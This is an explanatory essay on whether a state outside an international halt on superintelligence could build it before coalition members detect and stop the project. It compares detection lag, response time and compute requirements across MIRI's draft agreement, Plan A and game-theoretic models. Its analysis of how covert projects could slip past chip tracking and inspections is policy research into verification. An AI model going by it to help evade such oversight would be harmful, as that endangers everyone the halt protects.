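# Could a Country Outside an AI Halt Reach Superintelligence Before the Halting States Could Respond?

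## Proposals to halt superintelligence and the states that would stay outside

An international halt to superintelligence is a proposed agreement under which states would stop developing artificial intelligence (AI) beyond a set level and enforce that limit. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at all cognitive tasks. Advocates of a halt mainly fear that people would lose control of such a system, which could kill everyone. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI at around 10%, and argue that no government would accept such odds from any other technology. They want to delay superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe.

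The states that make such an agreement are members of the halt coalition, or simply the coalition. An outsider is a state or group that the halt does not bind, whether it works openly or in secret. The halt level is the highest AI capability the agreement allows. A covert project is a hidden effort by an outsider or a cheating member to build AI beyond the halt level. Superintelligence built anywhere would endanger everyone, so a halt with outsiders can work only if its members would notice and stop any project to build it before the project succeeded.

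Proposals for a halt rely on a few technical quantities. Developers make today's leading AI models in training runs, in which thousands of specialised chips process vast amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic steps, or operations (FLOP), it takes. By 2025, about 30 models had taken more than 10^25 operations (a one followed by 25 zeros) to train, the first of which was OpenAI's GPT-4.

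Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip that performs about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, they would perform 10^22 operations in about a week and 10^24 in about two years.

Algorithmic progress means that better methods achieve the same AI capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues put its historical rate at threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take about 4 × 10^21 in five years. A cap on the size of training runs therefore becomes less effective each year unless something also slows algorithmic progress.

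### A coalition led by the United States and China

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published their draft agreement in November 2025. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that keeps AI from advancing towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, while people keep using existing models.

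Under the draft, members would forbid any training run above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The cap is low enough that no developer could lawfully repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10^24 operations, or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities.

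To enforce a cap on operations, inspectors have to know where the chips are. Members would locate existing chips, move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities, and track new chips from the factory onwards. The drafters think this is feasible because the supply chain has so few companies. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft explains that Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on machines that only ASML builds.

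The draft also restricts research, which Scher and colleagues say they propose reluctantly. Their main reason is that algorithmic progress could speed up beyond its average pace. According to an estimate they cite, the transformer, the model design behind current language models, cut the operations needed for a given capability about sevenfold, or some two years of ordinary progress in one step. They also worry that approaches quite unlike today's might need far less computing power. Members would therefore bar work that pushes general-purpose AI towards superintelligence or sharply cuts the computing power it requires. Research on narrow applications such as medical diagnosis would still be allowed.

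In November 2025 Scher and colleagues judged these measures technically sufficient if states adopted them immediately, but warned that further advances could weaken them. The level at which their draft would halt AI depends on when states sign it, because developers get more out of 10^24 operations each year. If someone has already trained an AI that can automate much of AI research, capping training would no longer be enough. The coalition would also have to control how people run existing models, which Scher and colleagues expect would require far more invasive measures.

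Under the draft, the United States and China would be the first members and would form an Executive Council that decides unanimously. Other states would join over time. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all of them to do so because of the two founders' influence, the offer of security and access to AI infrastructure, and the threat of sanctions. Members would have to help with reasonable measures against any state that had not signed, or at least not obstruct them, but would not have to take such measures themselves. A member could also withdraw on 12 months' notice, during which the coalition could try to strip it of the means to pursue superintelligence.

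Estimates of how long a halt could last before outsiders caught up are rough. Scher and colleagues suggest that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, with no enforcement against anyone else, would last perhaps a couple of years before the next closest developer did. Both estimates are for catching up with the best existing AI, and Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how much further away superintelligence is. They list outsiders and covert state projects among the ways their proposed agreement could fail. They also foresee leaders having to weigh the danger of a covert project against the danger of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

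### A coalition that starts without the superpowers

A second plan, which could begin without Washington or Beijing, is written for the middle powers, meaning states that cannot seriously compete in a race to superintelligence or individually persuade a superpower to stop. Alone, such a state can do little more than ally with one of the superpowers and hope that the winner keeps control of its AI and respects its ally's sovereignty.

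The plan would instead have these states bind themselves to an agreement that takes effect once its signatories account for at least 20% of the world's economic output and at least 20% of its population. The threshold is meant to be low enough for middle powers to reach without a superpower, but high enough to give them some leverage. Waiting for it also spares the first signatories from provoking a superpower, or taking on heavy burdens, while they are too few to matter.

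Once the agreement took effect, members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. They would agree in advance which kinds of AI research cross a red line and what penalty each would bring, up to full economic isolation and, in extreme cases, a claimed right of self-defence. The plan borrows its methods for checking chips and training runs from schemes like the MIRI draft.

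Here the outsiders may be the two countries with the strongest AI industries. The coalition therefore cannot count on them being weak or slow, and has to change their minds. The drafters hope that each new member makes staying out more damaging, until one superpower sees that it could badly hurt its rival by joining, and the last holdouts face isolation. They concede that this depends on acting early. A government that believed superintelligence and lasting dominance were within reach might endure any embargo for the few years it needed.

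### A ceiling that rises in steps

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is a year-by-year story. The nonprofit's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *Plan A* is a recommendation, and its six authors do not predict that governments will adopt it. They put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, and one of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, discussed its prospects in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published.

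In the story, the United States and China strike a deal in 2029, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *Introducing Plan A*, an outline by a contributor to the scenario, explains how the deal works. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace the existing ones, of which the outline expects them to find 98.5%. They put these chips in licensed data centres that both sides' auditors can inspect. Companies keep training better models there, up to a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same time and rate. In the mid-2030s they stop raising it, at about the level of the most gifted humans, and set the resulting AIs to work on making superintelligence safe.

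Plan A's halt level rises for several years and then stays fixed. The plan avoids a long freeze at the outset, partly out of doubt that any such deal would last for many decades.

Plan A also takes the opposite approach to research from the MIRI draft. It would have companies publish their methods, everything "but the model weights", as Kokotajlo put it in Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, so that others can check their work and catch up. A country outside the agreement could read those methods too, so it would start with more knowledge than under the MIRI draft, but the members it faced would also be allowed far stronger AI.

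Other countries join Plan A after its two founders, and accounts of the plan differ on how much their joining matters. In the contributor's outline, they would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, but the plan could work without them because no other country can do much with AI on its own. Rodriguez and Cox describe a deal that would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or a part of the chip supply chain. Their version is more cautious, but a state with neither an AI programme nor a chip industry could still stay out at the start and try to acquire them later.

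### Politics in late 2026

Public calls for a halt came before most of the detailed proposals. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published a statement demanding a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Tens of thousands of people signed it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) cites polling in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Industry continued to pursue superintelligence, and soon after the statement appeared, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba announced a roadmap towards it with more than $53 billion of investment.

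By September 2026, some heads of AI companies were proposing a slower pace. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments that month. *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (Atlantic Council, 2026) presents experts' assessments of them. However, a halt of the kind described above needs governments, and company commitments do not bind them.

U.S. President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping discussed the subject later in September, during Xi's state visit to Washington. They agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits and to set up a channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI of every kind. The Chinese government's version of the text, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026),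 calls it an AI dialogue. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Expectations for the next round of talks, due in November, were modest. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would compare methods of testing advanced models before release. The plan included no commitment to slow development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

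Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The firmest result was that both leaders wanted humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, as Bessent said afterwards, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he argued that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead. That week the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. AsiaOne reported no separate session of the Dialogue and no limit on how far or how fast either country may develop AI.

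These steps fall well short of even the early stages MIRI imagines on the way to its agreement. In the first stage, the United States and China promise not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each starts to track its own chips and research. In the second, they open secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about their most powerful systems and give notice of major training runs. The incident channel matches one part of the second stage, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using it. In mid-November the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

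No halt is in force, and no state has yet signed the proposed agreement. Any estimate of how member states and outsiders would behave is therefore a forecast.

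## The condition, stated as a comparison of times

In a post about states that stay outside its proposed agreement, MIRI describes how one of them could end a halt. A state that believes it can reach superintelligence before anyone stops it may risk trying. Other states that learned of the attempt would probably try to sabotage it, but members with their own computing hardware might quit the agreement and join the race if they were unsure that sabotage would work. The outsider could therefore end the halt without reaching superintelligence, as long as members feared that it might succeed.

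Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call the time an actor would need to carry out a prohibited AI activity its "breakout time". They suggest lengthening it, for example by dismantling the chip supply chain, but don't say how long it has to be. For a dash to fail, its breakout time must be longer than the coalition needs to notice the attempt and stop it.

That answer has three parts. The outsider's time is the time an outsider needs to get from its starting point to superintelligence. The detection lag is the time between the start of its project and the coalition's having convincing evidence of it. The response time is what the coalition then needs to decide, act and have the action take effect. The condition is:

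**outsider's time > detection lag + response time**

Suppose an outsider needs 36 months to reach superintelligence. The coalition has convincing evidence after 12 months, takes 3 more to decide, and needs another 6 to make its action effective. It stops the project in month 21, with a margin of 15 months.

If better methods or more chips cut the outsider's time by three quarters, to 9 months, the condition fails by 12 months. A faster response would not help, because the outsider finishes 3 months before the coalition has its evidence. If the outsider needed 18 months, the coalition would have its evidence 6 months before the outsider finished, and could still respond in time if it took less than 6 months instead of 9.

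The three times affect each other. A larger project should finish sooner, but it needs more chips, which makes it easier to detect. Early sanctions or sabotage might slow a project without stopping it, giving the coalition more time to prepare a stronger response.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, derives a similar inequality for two rival countries that have both paused. If the weaker one secretly resumes, the leader can respond in time only if the time it takes to detect this plus the time it takes to restart its own programme is shorter than the time the weaker country takes to catch up. Gan makes an exception if the pause is due to end sooner anyway, since the leader is then exposed only for the time that remains.

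Gan's endpoint is the level at which the leader paused, which a cheat would reach well before superintelligence. The choice of endpoint can change the result. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes a leader that waits out a 36-month pause. The leader is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, because it does research much faster once it restarts.

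Gan's response, restarting development, also differs from the one MIRI has in mind. Restarting protects the leader's position but ends the pause. A coalition formed to prevent superintelligence has to stop the outsider instead.

### Why members would depend on it

The case that a halt needs this condition runs as follows:

1. Members restrain themselves only while restraint leaves them no worse off than racing.
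2. Being beaten to superintelligence would leave them worse off than racing.
3. Only a response in time would prevent an outsider from beating them.

It follows that members will keep a halt only while they can respond in time. This conclusion depends on the word "only" in the last premise. If a timely response were just one way to avoid being beaten, the argument would show that the condition is enough to protect members, but not that they need it.

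In Gan's numerical example, each country values survival at 1 and sole control of the strategic situation at 4, and two countries that both advance can expect to share control equally. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2.

With these values, a mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each country and a mutual race 1.0. A country that advances while its rival waits gets 3.2, and the rival gets 0.6. Both countries therefore prefer a mutual pause to a race, but each would rather race than wait while the other advances. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the choice of values for survival and control, so the example illustrates the argument without testing it.

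Governments sometimes keep agreements that no longer benefit them, out of habit or concern for their reputation, and sometimes abandon agreements that still do. The premise about self-interest is more plausible for a long halt with high stakes, where each new government would have reason to reconsider the agreement.

The premise about being beaten is open to challenge, because superintelligence might be as deadly for its builder as for everyone else. In Gan's example, waiting becomes better than racing once the chance of catastrophe in a two-way race exceeds about 53%, if the other values stay the same. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that no state that understood the danger would rush to build superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that even the winner would face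 substantial risks.

The last premise is too strong as stated. An outsider might never try to build superintelligence, or might try and fail for technical reasons. The halt might also end on schedule before the outsider finished. But members could not count on an outsider's incompetence or goodwill, and a halt meant to last until superintelligence is safe has no fixed end date. The only protection members control is a timely response.

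### A halt that is safe and a halt that lasts

A halt is safe if nobody builds superintelligence while it is in force. That depends on how long an outsider would actually take to build it, and how long the members would take to detect the attempt and respond. Whether members keep to the halt, and so whether it lasts, depends on what they believe those times to be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* makes the same point about its model of two competing states, whose decisions depend on how they perceive the danger.

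| | Members believe they could respond in time | Members doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| **They could** | The halt lasts, and outsiders cannot break it | Members may abandon a halt that was working |
| **They could not** | The halt lasts until an outsider tries and succeeds | Members may quit and race, with some reason |

The outsider's beliefs matter too. An outsider that underestimates the coalition may race to build superintelligence and fail, causing a crisis or a war. If it overestimates the coalition, it may never try, so the halt stays safe even if the condition is false. *Wouldn’t some nations reject a ban?* urges states to make it plain in advance that they would use force, so that nobody miscalculates.

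Better information would not settle every case. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes a situation in which both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, yet each may race for fear that the other will. Proof that each could respond in time might be enough to keep both in the agreement. In another situation, the leading state wants to pause, but the state behind sees a small chance of overtaking it and does not fear catastrophe enough to hold back. Reassuring the state behind would achieve little, because it is not racing out of fear that the leader will race, so the leader would have to be able to stop it.

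A halt may not last even if the condition holds and everyone believes that it does. Members will stay only if they can respond in time, but they may still leave for other reasons, such as the cost of monitoring or the military and economic gains that outsiders make well short of superintelligence.

Gan's example shows how monitoring costs alone could end an agreement. The number of chips doubles every six months during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later has more computing power and catches up faster. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after a year and 5.74 after two. Detection must therefore become quicker, which costs more. By month 24, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost each country about 1.8 of the 2.5 that the pause is worth to it. That leaves 0.7, less than the 1.0 it would get from racing, so neither country would pay for the monitoring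 even though both could still detect cheating in time.

In this example the two countries can sustain the pause until month 18.9. If the leader needs a month to restart its programme, the pause can last only until month 14.8, and if it needs two months, only until month 10.9. Each month of delay shortens the pause by about four months.

A fixed standard for inspectors can also become too lenient over time. Suppose the parties agree that monitoring must expose any violation within a year. That is fast enough at the start of Gan's pause, but a country that began to cheat in month 12 would need only 8.61 months to catch up. Inspectors who caught it ten months after it began would meet the standard but be too late.

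How fast the margin shrinks depends on the agreement. Gan assumes that the cheat can use the growing stock of chips. The chip tracking in the MIRI draft is meant to prevent that, and MIRI expects the stock held by outsiders to shrink as chips break down or become obsolete. Any continued algorithmic progress would shrink the margin. The condition could hold when states sign and fail some years later, or fail at first and hold later, so members would have to keep checking it.

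### How unlikely is unlikely enough

No coalition could establish that it is impossible for an outsider to build superintelligence first, because nobody knows any of the three times exactly. A usable condition is that the outsider's time will exceed the detection lag plus the response time with at least some agreed probability.

In the example above, a margin of 15 months looks comfortable. But suppose that 12 months is only the average detection lag and that convincing evidence is equally likely to turn up in any month. The response still takes 9 months. To stop an outsider that needs 36 months, the coalition must have its evidence within 27, and the chance of that is about 89%. The same calculation for other outsiders gives the following:

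| Outsider's time (months) | Margin with average detection lag (months) | Chance of stopping the project |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | −12 | 0% |
| 18 | −3 | 53% |
| 36 | +15 | 89% |
| 64 | +43 | 99% |

A coalition could be 99% sure of stopping an outsider only if the outsider needed more than five years to reach superintelligence, although detection and response together take 21 months on average. The risk also grows with the number of attempts. If five outsiders made separate attempts during a long halt, each with the 89% chance of being stopped, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 43%.

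Deterring an attempt takes much less monitoring than reliably stopping one. At the start of Gan's pause, a 32% chance of catching a cheater within the 12-month window is enough to deter cheating. A cheater that the leader catches ends up in a race worth 1.0, and one that escapes gets 3.2, so cheating is worth 2.5 on average, the same as complying. But with that much monitoring, a cheater that tried anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

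By Gan's formula, keeping that figure to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring, which is about three and a half times the most either country would pay for. So two countries could have good reason to keep an agreement that would probably fail if one of them broke it.

Deterrence might be acceptable between ordinary strategic rivals, but it is a weak guarantee where a single success could kill everyone, because it relies on every potential cheat judging its chances and interests as the model assumes. The coalition would have to choose a level of risk, and arms control offers only loose guidance. The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed for a margin of about a year, but they were guarding against a bomb, not a technology that might end human control.

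### Three kinds of project

The halting states would seem to have easily enough time to respond to a small state without advanced chips. MIRI argues that such a state could not train leading models in a reasonable time. If the coalition included the United States, China and their close allies, it would also be virtually impossible for an outsider to make state-of-the-art chips. The outsider would then need time to build a chip industry or smuggle in chips.

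Both the outsider's time and the detection lag should run from the first deliberate step towards building AI beyond the halt level. If the coalition counted only from the first large training run, it would leave out the years of hoarding chips and recruiting researchers, when it might have noticed the project.

The outsider's starting point can also change. Researchers might move to the small state, or a member might secretly move its own forbidden work there, as MIRI warns. An outsider that obtained a large stock of chips or a stolen model would need much less time to reach superintelligence, and the coalition would have to revise its estimate.

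A large state with its own chips is harder to stop even if it hides nothing. If its government announced the project openly, the halting states would know about it almost immediately and would have nearly all of the project's duration to respond. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country with existing chips might build superintelligence quickly, whereas building the infrastructure might take a decade or more if the world had scrapped its chips and chip factories. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI.

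The greater difficulty may be the response. If the outsider had nuclear weapons, the coalition might never agree on an action strong enough to stop it. The response time would then have no limit, and the condition would fail however good the coalition's intelligence was and however slowly the outsider worked. A coalition of middle powers would face this problem from the start if the United States and China stayed out.

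The same comparison applies to a member that cheats with a covert project. The project would start from the halt level, with trained researchers and perhaps a large stock of chips. Inspections should shorten the detection lag, though the cheating state would know what inspectors look for. It would also have a reason to stay in the agreement, because the MIRI draft would require a withdrawing state to help neutralise its own chip clusters.

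A long detection lag makes cheating more tempting and harder to respond to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing AI firms whose advances stay hidden until deployment. A longer lag lets a firm build a larger lead before its rival can respond, so the firm gains more by breaking a shared commitment to slow down. The model is about companies, but a government with a hidden laboratory would have a similar incentive.

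Gan finds that equally capable members would have no time to respond to cheating, because any secret progress immediately puts the cheater ahead. If the threshold is superintelligence, the other members have as long as it takes to get there from the halt level, but they would be safe only if no smaller lead could decide the contest.

The coalition's own rules could slow it down. If the United States or China cheated, it could use its veto on the draft's Executive Council to block a joint response and leave the other to act alone. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers chips with built-in security processors that would let rivals verify how each uses its hardware. With checks in nearly real time, the other members could leave the agreement as soon as they detected a violation, so the cheater would have to gain a decisive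 lead within perhaps hours. Leaving would protect them from being overtaken but would also end the halt. To preserve the halt, they would still need enough time to shut down the covert project.

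## How much computing power an outsider would need

How long an outsider would need to build superintelligence depends partly on how many operations the task requires and how fast the outsider's chips can perform them. The chips' combined speed is simple to calculate, but nobody knows how many operations are required.

Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, would perform about 5 × 10^23 operations in a year at 10^15 operations a second each. At the same rate, a hidden stock of 500,000 H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10^28 in a year. It would pass the draft's limit of 10^24 in about half an hour and reach 10^26 in under three days.

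Half a million chips would be a lot to hide, but a state that already had a large AI industry might be able to do it. Plan A's outline expects governments to trace 98.5% of chips. If the world had 33 million H100-equivalents, the untraced 1.5% would be about 500,000, though one project would be unlikely to hold them all.

Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 runs at half its top speed but uses a low-precision number format that doubles that speed, so the result is again 10^15 operations per second. They call this realistic but optimistic. A less efficient project might take two or three times as long.

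### Repeating today's models

AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret, so analysts have had to guess. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, published some of the company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took under 10^26 operations to train. That count includes reinforcement learning, the stage after learning from text in which a model practises tasks such as writing code.

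A project with 500,000 hidden H100s could therefore match the computation behind most of these models in under three days. It would lack Anthropic's methods and data, however, and Anthropic believes that it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A newcomer might need many times as many operations for the same result, plus more for experiments and failed runs. But even 100 times 10^26 operations, or 10^28, would take the hidden chips less than eight months.

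backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Plan A has companies publish their methods on the assumption that only monitored clusters are big enough to use them. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the strongest Claude models, Fable and Mythos, could have taken more than 10^26, perhaps 3 × 10^26 for the first version of Fable. Nesov also guessed that methods have since improved about threefold, so that a model of that level would now take about 10^26. For Anthropic's next, larger model Nesov expected something like 1.5 × 10^27. The 500,000 chips would reach that in about five weeks.

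Some forecasters estimate the requirement for superintelligence by extending this series of training runs, which goes from a little over 10^25 for GPT-4 to around 10^26 for many of the leading models of 2026 and perhaps 10^27 for the next ones. But nobody knows how far the series must extend to reach superintelligence. Estimates for existing models are uncertain too. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took the equivalent of 50,000 H100s to train, then halved the guess to 25,000 after Kaplan's article.

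A hidden project of this size could train models like today's, so whether it has enough computing power depends on how much more superintelligence would take. If superintelligence takes 10^28 operations, a shortage of chips would delay the project by months. If it takes 10^30, the same chips would need 63 years, and the outsider would have to find better methods or many more chips.

### Brains and evolution

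Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to estimate the computing power required without relying on the latest models. It covers transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did, which is a lower bar than superintelligence.

Cotra compared training an AI with several biological processes. The one that took the least computation was a single human's learning. If a brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 over 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds. Evolution took the most, with roughly 10^41 operations performed by all the nervous systems that lived from the first neurons to the first humans. Cotra gave most of the weight to estimates in between, which were based on the computation needed to train an artificial network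 as large as the brain.

These figures span 17 orders of magnitude. The 500,000 hidden chips would take half an hour to perform a human lifetime's worth of operations and about six trillion years to perform evolution's.

In 2022 Cotra moved her central forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, partly because a lower bar than the one in her original report seemed enough. The report is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows why a coalition can't treat the computing requirement as a known quantity and simply set a limit below it. The report's lowest estimate, 10^24 operations, happens to equal MIRI's limit on training runs. A child's brain shows that this many operations can be enough for some learning process, but not that anyone knows how to write the program.

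### Byrnes's argument for a much smaller requirement

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn the way the brain does, expects someone to write such a program eventually. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that AI with human ability and speed would need about one gaming graphics card, even to train it from scratch.

In 2025, language models could not found a company and build it into a large business without human help, and Byrnes expects that they never will, however large they become. People can, even though the design of the human brain fits in a fairly small genome and evolution had little time to alter it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The same brain, unmodified, also invented farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes from this that there is a fairly simple learning algorithm that language models lack.

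A different algorithm might not follow the relationship between computing power and performance that researchers have measured for language models. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to need a thousandth of the operations that went into language models in 2022, based on what the brain appears to compute. Tens of thousands of actors around the world could use the method once it was known.

If a single chip were enough to build superintelligence, the coalition's chip controls would fail. One chip as fast as an H100 performs about 3 × 10^22 operations in a year. Under MIRI's draft, the owner would have to report a run of that size, but no inspector would be watching a single chip. A small state would be about as dangerous as a large one. Byrnes thinks knowing where the giant data centres are would help governments only slightly.

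One objection is that companies spending billions would have found such a powerful method if it existed. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive many years after they become possible, but notes that people took a long time to put wheels on suitcases. Neuroscientists have also studied the cortex, the brain's outer layer, for decades without agreeing on how it learns.

The cortex is good evidence that the algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence that people will find it soon or that it would run on a gaming card. The gaming card claim depends on a view of the brain's computations that Byrnes states in the essay without defending. Byrnes also expected language models to remain ordinary research tools, but IT之家 reported that by late 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, was describing AI that had begun to take on algorithmic research. That makes language models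 less likely to be a dead end, but it does not make the coalition any safer, because they might find the method that needs less computing power.

### Whether better methods need large computers

Another reply to Byrnes is that most past progress in AI methods has depended on large-scale computing. Davidson (2026) illustrates this in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* with a hypothetical technique that makes training only 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. Someone with a few chips would gain little from it and might discard it after testing it.

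*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the apparent improvement in algorithms came from two changes whose benefit grows with scale: the switch to the transformer, and a later correction to how much data a model of a given size should train on. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives an example of how this can mislead. Suppose the transformer beat its predecessor by some factor at the scale of 2018 and by ten times that factor at the scale of 2025. An analyst comparing the two designs would record a tenfold gain over those seven years, even if nobody had a new idea in that time. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the gain from better algorithms would have been far smaller had training runs not grown.

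If this is right, the people most likely to find better ways of training language models are those with big clusters, whom the coalition can hope to locate. But the evidence comes from language models and their predecessors, and Byrnes is worried about a new kind of algorithm. Byrnes even counts the finding in favour of the 2025 argument, because if researchers found most of the available gains soon after adopting the transformer, they might also quickly find most of the gains from a new kind of algorithm.

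Small-scale experiments suggest that progress does not depend entirely on large computers. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the publicly known methods and public data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10^19 operations, a hundred-thousandth of MIRI's limit. They tested the models on fairly easy questions. Over the six years, better data cut the operations needed for a given score 12-fold, and better model designs cut them 3.7-fold. If the two gains multiply, the requirement fell about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

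An outsider could copy public data and designs, but companies keep some of what they know private. In *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a critic of Byrnes's 2026 post compares three families of models on a common-sense test. Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, both from 2023, with about a tenth of the computation, and the Gopher paper describes nothing that obviously explains the difference. The critic offers this as proof that large efficiency gains are real. The comparison also suggests that a capable team without the right know-how can need ten times as much computation as a team that has it.

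### How fast the requirement falls

Estimates of the yearly gain differ widely. Scher and colleagues put it at threefold, and Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), put it at about sixfold. Byrnes rejects both rates for training, and thinks that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, add up to less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. That figure excludes data. The table applies each rate to an imaginary system that would take 10^28 operations today.

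| Source of the rate | Yearly gain | Time for a hundredfold drop | Operations needed after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 2.6 years | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Scher and colleagues | 3-fold | 4.2 years | 4 × 10^25 |
| Patel and Han (small models) | 1.9-fold | 7.3 years | 4 × 10^26 |
| Byrnes (core algorithm only) | 1.3-fold | 17.6 years | 2.7 × 10^27 |

At the sixfold rate, a project that would occupy 500,000 H100s for almost eight months today would take the same chips under an hour in five years. At Byrnes's rate, it would still take about two months. For a halt of five or ten years, uncertainty about the rate therefore matters as much as uncertainty about the starting requirement.

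All of these rates come from years in which AI companies were racing, and a halt might well slow progress. A cap on the size of training runs would keep members from making the gains that appear only at larger scales. A ban on research would also take people out of the field. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds are critical to progress at the frontier. If those people stopped publishing, an outsider would have to rely on its own researchers.

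A halt could also prevent progress from speeding up. McCandlish expects capabilities to improve faster as AI does more of the research, even if training runs don't grow much. If members halted before building such AI, an outsider couldn't steal it from them.

Some of these brakes would not slow a large hidden project. It could train at whatever scale its chips allowed, and half a million H100s could run a 10^24-operation experiment every half hour. Its researchers could also use any AI that already existed.

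Davidson doubts that the dependence on scale slows progress much, because AI companies probably measure their gains every few months, and their training runs grow too little in that time to distort the measurements. If so, the high rates that companies report are mostly real, and progress might continue at a similar pace even with a fixed stock of chips. The argument concerns companies that use AI to improve AI, so it would apply to an outsider only if the outsider had AI of that quality.

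Average rates also hide jumps like the transformer, and the next one could come with little warning. A coalition that relied on a slow average rate would need a reserve large enough to absorb such a jump.

### MIRI's caps and the reasons for them

The caps in MIRI's draft would not bind outsiders, but they would limit the AI that outsiders could steal or copy from members and the number of chips that could leak out.

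The limits on clusters and on training runs work together. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, so the coalition could leave smaller clusters alone without giving anyone a practical way to break the ban. Scher and colleagues also chose 16 because hardly any private individuals own that many and smaller clusters are harder to find. They think the coalition might have to lower the number to eight.

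The draft also limits memory and the speed of the connections between chips, so that nobody can get round the rule by spreading one large run over many small sites. Members would have 120 days to hand over a register of their clusters, listing the location, type and number of chips, and would update it every 90 days.

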